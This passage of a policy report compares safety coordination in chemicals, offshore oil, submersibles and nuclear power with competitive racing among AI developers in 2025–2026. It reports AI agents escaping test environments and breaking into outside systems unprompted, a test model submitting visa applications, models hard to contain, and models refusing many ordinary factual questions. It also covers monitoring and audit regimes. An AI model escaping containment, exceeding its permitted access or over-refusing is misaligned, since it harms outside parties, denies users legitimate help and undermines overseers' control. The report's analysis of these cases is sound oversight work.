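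Certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after 2005 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. But an earlier draft of that paper, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), also found no significant reduction in accidents from membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Other companies may have caught up by then, or the early benefit may have faded.

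These results count against the idea that coordination failed for lack of audits. One likely reason for them is that the auditors certified a management system, which a plant can have while its emissions stay high. A company that passed its audit had no new reason to improve.

### Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The disaster killed 11 people and spilled about 5 million barrels of oil, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The national commission that investigated it found that BP and its two main contractors had saved time and money through a series of decisions whose risks they did not fully appreciate. The cement that one contractor, Halliburton, had prepared for the well repeatedly failed the company's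 own laboratory tests. The commission set out its proposals for the industry in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

The way oil companies coordinated on safety was part of the problem. Their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), wrote technical standards that the federal government adopted as regulations, but it also lobbied against rules that would cost its members money. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could easily reach. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing a well's cement and none for the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed, both of which went wrong on Deepwater Horizon.

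Some large companies went well beyond these rules, but their example did not raise the standard for the whole industry. Exxon rebuilt its safety management after its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Shell, for many years the leading operator in the Gulf, used the "safety case" there and urged the rest of the industry to adopt it. In this method, which Britain required but the United States did not, an operator identifies a rig's hazards and shows how it controls them. For most of a decade, API resisted a federal requirement for comparable safety management systems, and the government imposed one only after the blowout.

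The commission also compared US and European waters, where many of the same companies worked under different rules. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate of offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters. Because many companies operated in both regions, their own practices are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though differences in the type of work could explain part of it.

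The commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO because government inspectors could not match the industry's expertise or salaries. It insisted that the institute be independent of API. It also pointed out that, because the oil under federal waters belongs to the public, the government could require membership from any company that wanted to drill there. The obstacles were that oil companies varied more than nuclear utilities, moved their rigs from place to place, guarded their technology, and feared that acting together would break competition law.

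API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization in 2011, with voluntary membership. By May 2016, according to the National Academies, the Center had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers as members. WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further* put the industry at about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* (2016) called the Center a good step but said it was not independent and its fees kept companies out. It recommended a single independent body that every offshore company would have to join. The Center's director replied in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that the Center already shared its work with non-members. In 2025 the Center was still part of API.

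The Center accredits the auditors who check operators' safety management systems and awards certificates to companies that pass. HWCG (2025), a consortium that contains oil spills, counted 45 certificates issued to 24 companies since 2013. A company that does badly has to deal with the federal regulator, but it does not face the pressure from peers and insurers that a nuclear utility faces over its INPO grades.

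Drilling in the Gulf has become safer since the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Claims Journal's *Oil Drilling in Gulf Safer, but Concerns Linger, Report Says* (2023) credits a new federal safety agency, the Center for Offshore Safety and better technology. These all arrived within a few years, so nobody can say how much the Center contributed. Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil* reports that the National Academies also found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture. Federal inspectors still had little power over contractors, who employ 80 percent of the workers on rigs.

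### The company that would not join

The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan's hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

Operators of passenger submersibles normally have them classed, which means that an independent society checks the design against published rules, follows the construction and testing, and inspects the craft regularly afterwards. OceanGate refused to do this for Titan, whose hull was made largely of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a deep-diving craft. In 2019 the company said that briefing outsiders on every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that operators' errors caused most accidents, and that classification did little to prevent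 such errors.

In March 2018 more than three dozen specialists signed a letter, drafted through a committee of the Marine Technology Society, urging Rush to have an outside body oversee OceanGate's tests. They warned that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe, with "serious consequences for everyone in the industry". Rush carried on. In January 2018, OceanGate had dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he reported safety defects. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint.

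The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where managers silenced concerns by threatening dismissal. OceanGate had also exploited confusion about which rules applied to it. People aboard heard a loud bang on a dive in 2022, and the hull's sensors showed a change afterwards, but the company kept diving without investigating properly. The Coast Guard criticised OSHA's slow response to Lochridge and called for stronger regulation of submersibles.

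Specialists said that classed submersibles had gone decades without a passenger's death, so the loss of Titan is weak evidence against classification itself. Coordination failed because classification was optional and OceanGate went without it. OceanGate's peers identified the danger five years before the loss, but the company did not need their approval to find customers or to launch from Canada into international waters.

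### What coordination can cost

Competitors who meet to discuss safety can also agree not to compete on it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a cartel that had grown out of technical meetings between German carmakers. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The companies agreed on tank sizes for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and assured one another that none would clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. They had the technology to do better, and their agreement removed the risk that a rival would use it.

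King and Lenox point out that laws against cartels limit how far an industry association can punish its members, which is one reason Responsible Care relied on persuasion. A regulator that imposes the penalties itself avoids this problem.

Established firms can also use safety standards to keep newcomers out. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a new device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which many states and cities had made law. He helped write a question to the committee, and its chairman drafted an answer implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.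 Safety rules can also hurt newcomers unintentionally. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported fears that unlimited liability for spills would raise insurance costs beyond what smaller oil companies could afford, although such liability would also give every company a stronger reason to be careful.

A regulator that depends on an industry's help may become too lenient. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, the agency that policed offshore drilling before 2010 was also responsible for maximising revenue from it. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned OSHA inspections, meaning those not prompted by an accident or complaint. The evidence that members' plants were safer, which would justify fewer inspections, is weak, especially after 1995.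 The commission also describes how federal regulators left the storage of toxic coal ash largely to a voluntary plan by electric utilities. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

Common methods can also spread a mistake to every company at once. Two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, members of Congress compared the spill plans of the five largest oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico and found that the plans were almost identical and had been prepared by the same contractor. Four of the five mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live there. Each company could say that its plan matched normal industry practice, but none was ready for a large deepwater blowout.

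### Conditions for success

Comparing these cases with nuclear power suggests five conditions for successful coordination: one firm's failure hurts the others, others can see how each firm behaves, misconduct has real consequences, there are few firms, and a government is ready to step in. The table applies these conditions to four industries. Because the conditions come partly from these cases, the table can show which ones seem to matter most but cannot prove that the list is right.

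| | Nuclear operators | Chemicals, before 2005 | Offshore oil, since 2011 | Deep-sea submersibles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Disputed | Strong |
| Visible conduct | Peer inspections and shared grades | Companies assessed themselves | Outside audits, incomplete accident data | Specialists knew that Titan was unclassed |
| Real sanctions | Peers, insurers and the regulator | No expulsions by 2000 | Mostly left to the regulator | None against a company that stayed out |
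| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 1,500 | More than 1,000 | Very few |
| State ready to step in | Yes | For the law, but not for the industry's codes | Yes, but weak over contractors | Not in time |

Shared fate gives an industry a reason to organise. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, found them only in industries that the public or the government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control. Belief in a shared fate varies by industry. In 2010 the chairman of a large nuclear utility said that "we sink or swim together", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. API responded to the commission by insisting that one incident should not cast doubt on the whole oil industry, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. Chemical companies and submersible builders knew they shared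 a fate, but this did not produce enough discipline in either industry.

Making conduct visible helps only if people watch the right measures. BP reported that its injuries and spills fell by about 75 percent between 1999 and 2009. During that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that managers had watched injury rates while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent disasters. The Center for Offshore Safety has a related weakness. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, credits it with improving companies' management systems but finds its voluntary accident data incomplete.

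Responsible Care is the clearest test of whether outside scrutiny can improve companies' performance without sanctions. Certification let outsiders see more of what members were doing, but the consequences of poor results stayed much the same, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. Similarly, the utility that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted warnings from well-informed peers until the regulator shut the plant down.

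The number of firms seems to matter less than the other conditions. Watching 26 utilities is easier than watching 1,500 chemical companies, but the submersible industry was tiny and still could not restrain OceanGate. Aviation has many airlines and manufacturers, and it coordinates well because regulators can bind all of them. A small membership can also be a sign that most of an industry has stayed out, which is why the Center for Offshore Safety had only 30 members in 2016.

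Of the conditions for successful coordination, a government ready to step in has the strongest support, because it can supply two of the others. It can punish a company that ignores its peers, and it can make the whole industry face consequences for one company's accident when the public does not. Customers and investors did not hold BP's blowout against other oil companies, but the government halted deepwater drilling for all of them. Government involvement is not enough if the government adopts the industry's own weak standards, as it did in the Gulf before 2010.

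## Evidence of racing among AI developers

Investigators of Deepwater Horizon and Titan could question those involved and read internal records. Few outsiders have had that kind of access to AI developers, so most of the evidence about racing comes from the companies' policies, from leaks and from public statements.

Showing that racing has harmed safety requires evidence that a developer cut safety work or loosened a safety standard, and that it did so because of a rival. Fast releases alone are not enough, because the developer's researchers may have become more productive. A company's own explanation at the time is usually the best guide to its reasons, but it may blame competitors for a decision that it made to please investors or save money.

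### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's anonymous sources attributed the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The Decoder noted that the company revised its safety framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its reviews.

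This account is the most direct evidence of racing from 2025 because it describes a cut in testing time and attributes the cut to a rival. Less testing time does not always mean less testing, since software can run in a day what once took a team a month by hand. However, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, and it is not obvious that automation would have found those in a week.

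Developers have also released models before publishing the reports on their safety tests. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

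These cases are weak evidence of racing. A company can finish its tests on time and write them up late, and none of the three companies cited a rival as the reason for its delay. The delays still mattered, because customers were using the models for weeks before outsiders could see what the developers had tested.

### Rules that loosen when rivals are careless

The largest developers have written safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they intend to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

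The full wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower than the summary. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards for that type of danger only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

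Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four versions of its framework, published on 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The latest, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows Google to consider rivals' models when deciding whether its own is safe enough to release. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. This passage contains no equivalent of OpenAI's three conditions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

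| Developer | Latest wording found | What a rival's conduct allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, still in use on 1 September 2026 | Lower safeguards for one type of danger | Little added risk, a public announcement, and more protection than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | A judgement that its own release adds little risk | For models that greatly speed up AI research, rivals count only in decisions about security |
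| Anthropic | 8 July 2026, still current on 2 December | Development without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | A promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if its closest competitors all have strong safeguards |

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single decision, because refusing to give dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But it causes problems when every developer reasons this way. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, two developers are at 8, and a third releases a model at 3. Under OpenAI's clause, the first two could in principle drop to just above 3. The clause prevents a downward spiral because they could not go below the third developer, but it means the least careful developer sets the minimum for the others. The main protection is then the requirement about overall risk, and OpenAI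 itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

These passages show that developers expect rivals to be careless and want to be free to respond, but they don't show that any developer has used such a clause. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and apparently has not announced any.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Even then, an exception in place since October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

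On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with two lists, one of things it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of things it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far.

Anthropic cited competition as a reason for revising its safety policy. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made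 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

This is the strongest documentary evidence of racing, because a leading developer loosened a standard and named competition as a cause. It also supports Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic revises its safety proposals when they get in its way. But Anthropic also made the change because it had come to think that specific lists of required safeguards were too rigid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that attributing the change to competitive pressure oversimplified it but did not seem wrong.

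Anthropic also made the change in advance, writing that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals do not, "has not yet arisen". The change loosened a promise about future conduct, and nobody has shown that Anthropic did less safety work as a result. The same revision added a requirement that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

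Anthropic has kept a conditional promise to delay development if it is in the lead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors who all have strong safeguards. If only one competitor finds a better safeguard that is no more expensive to use, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay until it has done so. Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other circumstances.

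*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automating research, on the basis of the models it expected to build. Anthropic roughly defines a "highly capable" model as one that passes this threshold, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed specified safeguards before Anthropic could continue training. For highly capable models, the current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic's rivals are clearly behind or all well protected. These conditions may soon matter, and Anthropic may have trouble establishing either. Outsiders cannot tell whether its present safeguards would have met the old requirement.

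Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and only the February 2026 revision rests on an argument about competitors. Its published list of changes shows that developers also loosen rules for other reasons. In October 2024, it raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six because frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that they added little to the dangers in question. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic may have narrowed the standard to meet a release deadline, but a developer can face such a deadline even without a rival.

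### What people inside the companies say

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement about competitive pressure, had more than 1,100 signatures by July 2026. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer, who all help set the pace of development, signed it. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that international competition would leave less and less margin for error.

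Such testimony is good evidence that insiders feel pressure to keep up, but much weaker evidence that the pressure has reduced safety, because the statement does not describe any test that a company skipped or standard that it lowered. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause now but wanted one to be possible later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

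The companies' leaders also have an interest in this description of their situation, because if no company can slow down alone, OpenAI can't be blamed for failing to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That interest does not make the description false, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model shows how firms could sincerely want a rule while racing without one. But the statement's hundreds of signatures are not independent observations, since they all endorse the same text.

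A later Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back.

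If the employees are right, the companies have developed capabilities faster than the means to control them. Amodei worries about this gap, but it could arise in a company without competitors. Neither company had released the models, so the report is also evidence of some restraint in deployment. If a company released one of them over its staff's objections because a competitor was about to launch, that would be evidence of racing.

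Outside experts share the insiders' concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity rating, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave this risk a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if organisations took no new precautions. With practical precautions, the estimate fell below 10 percent. These figures are expert judgments, and the paper warns against treating them as real-world frequencies.

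### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers to accelerate.

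A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the threshold to exclude cases in which AI only kept progress from slowing down. Anthropic said the change was an attempt to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define, and did not mention rivals.

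Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and the laboratory attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October figures may already have been out of date, or the two statements may describe different things.

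Neither finding meets the test for racing. METR attributes the speed-up to Anthropic gaining a better research tool, which any company would probably use even if it had no competitors. Faster progress does make a given amount of care less adequate. If safety testing takes two months, it takes up a third of the interval when a new level of capability arrives every six months, but two-thirds when one arrives every three months. A company that wants to keep its schedule will then be tempted to shorten the tests. A faster pace is therefore a reason to check whether developers have cut testing, but it isn't evidence that they have.

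Release dates are easier to observe. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos but withholds it from general release |
| June and July | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the US government makes OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 |
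| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model |
| 12–13 September | Company heads call for a slowdown |
| 9 November | Anthropic completes the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models about two months after calling for restraint. The calls did not stop releases, though nobody had promised to stop them. The release dates are weak evidence of whether the calls slowed development, because a model released in November may have finished most of its training before September. The interval before September is also a poor baseline because, as Nolan describes, the government imposed some of the summer's delays. The dates therefore do not measure how quickly the companies would have moved if left alone.

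### When developers held back

Competition does not always stop a developer from accepting a delay that its rivals do not share. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, although other customers would have paid for it. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause less than two months earlier, but the weaker policy did not mean that it would release everything it built.

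Selective release also benefited Anthropic by drawing attention to the model's abilities without requiring the company to stop developing stronger ones. By summer, customers had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic slowed deployment, but as far as anyone can tell, it did not slow development.

OpenAI held back some of its training after an accident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside companies' systems without anyone having told them to. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold. It admitted that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used computing power equal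 to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used.

The pause lasted two weeks, about a seventh of the longest lead since GPT-4's, so it carried some commercial risk, but not much. The hold on the largest run was probably more costly. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI never promised to wait for its competitors to stop.

OpenAI's handling of its unreleased model Astra is better evidence that a company's own rule can restrain it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, the highest level in its framework. It therefore slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that rule while competing with the same rivals and followed it when doing so was expensive.

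In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, but it still linked to the April 2025 framework, which the company had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting. OpenAI also acknowledged that before the July incident its monitoring had not covered all the training in which models used tools. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

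Each of these could be a sign of haste, but no one has produced evidence that a competitor was the reason for any of them. A company can leave a gap in its monitoring because it is hurrying to beat Google, or because its engineers did not foresee that the gap mattered, just as de Havilland's engineers did not foresee what their pressure tests would hide.

### The missing comparison

Hausman compared nuclear plants that entered competitive markets with plants that did not. No similar comparison is possible for frontier AI because every developer at the frontier has close rivals, as did every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

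The closest available comparison is with OpenAI's own past. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it was ahead of everyone else, but gave some testers less than a week with o3, after it had lost that lead. This fits the racing explanation well. But between the two models, OpenAI also automated many of its tests, began releasing models much more often, gained years of experience with similar systems, and grew from a research laboratory into a company with hundreds of millions of customers. Any of these changes might have shortened testing even if Google and Anthropic had never caught up.

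Pressure from investors is another possible cause. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), Connor Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint. Even a monopolist about to sell shares would have reason to avoid delays. Altman said that safety concerns would postpone OpenAI's sale, which suggests that at least one company felt this pressure and chose to reduce it.

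The examples of restraint also don't show what developers would have done without rivals. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the July incident, but without rivals it might have paused for six months, or it might have felt less public scrutiny and not paused at all. The known cases are also not a fair sample, because unhappy employees are more likely to leak a rushed test than a thorough one, and companies are more likely to publicise a model they held back than a check they dropped.

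Competition has changed what at least one leading developer is willing to promise, and anonymous insiders say that it shortened testing at another. It is unknown how much less safe the models are as a result. Internal schedules could help show whether competition caused the shorter testing. If a company repeatedly shortened tests in the days after a rival announced a model, but not when its own managers merely wanted an earlier release date, competition would be hard to dismiss as the cause. Developers do not publish such schedules, but METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can get access to similarly sensitive internal data.

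## What AI developers have agreed on so far

Anthropic chose to give METR access to its internal data and decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. Most of what AI developers have agreed on depends on the same kind of consent. Each arrangement's value depends on what the company has promised, who would notice if it broke the promise, and what consequences it would face.

### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

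The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes advice on safety testing, and in March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities they find in their models. A member that withheld a discovery would probably get away with it, because the Forum does not inspect its members the way INPO inspects reactors and has no real penalty to impose.

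In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

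Two direct competitors tested each other's models and published some unflattering findings, which airlines and carmakers rarely do. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not have delayed their release, and neither company had to fix anything the tests found.

A June 2026 executive order lets AI developers give US national security agencies early access to check the models that are best at hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

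### The September calls and the embedded evaluators

On Saturday 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei published his essay calling on developers to pace the frontier. Within days, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed that development should slow down. OpenAI had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

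The calls produced one specific promise, though they committed nobody to a slower schedule. Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, and he committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

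An evaluator who works inside the company can see things that a test of a finished model cannot reveal, such as whether managers shortened a safety review after a rival announced a release. The argument about racing has lacked this evidence. But the evaluators cannot stop a training run, and a company that found them inconvenient could revoke their access with no consequence except embarrassment. The inspectors whom the NRC stations at nuclear plants have similar access, but they are backed by an agency that can shut the plant. Karpf's complaint about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was essentially that AI evaluators lack this backing.

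### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

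The first layer is a set of internal controls that should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent the model from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Such unintended access had become an urgent problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models reaching the internet from test environments and entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

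The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

An internal team can help only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord addresses this problem with the board committee, which gives the team and the auditors someone above the managers to report to. Similarly, INPO's president took his complaints about Peach Bottom to the utility's board.

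The auditor has to establish whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the accord does not set a level of safety that every company must aim for, so a developer with lax controls that work as designed could pass. Under Responsible Care, the chemical companies' auditors certified management systems in much the same way, with no measurable effect. Gan adds that the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so customers and rivals may never learn who did badly.

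### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up to handle AI. Stan (2026) reported the full list on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

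The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company also writes its own standards, and there is no set date for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

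Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it carries no sanction beyond the disapproval of the task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. In October its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" when something went wrong. They first dealt with the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. The task force has until about 12 February to decide how the government should handle the technology.

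Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). This could become the most useful part of the effort, since developers now learn about one another's failures mainly from press releases and leaks. The system's designers will have to decide what happens to a company that reports honestly. The FAA found that pilots reported more freely to an agency that could not punish them, but this system would be run by officials who have just threatened companies that report late.

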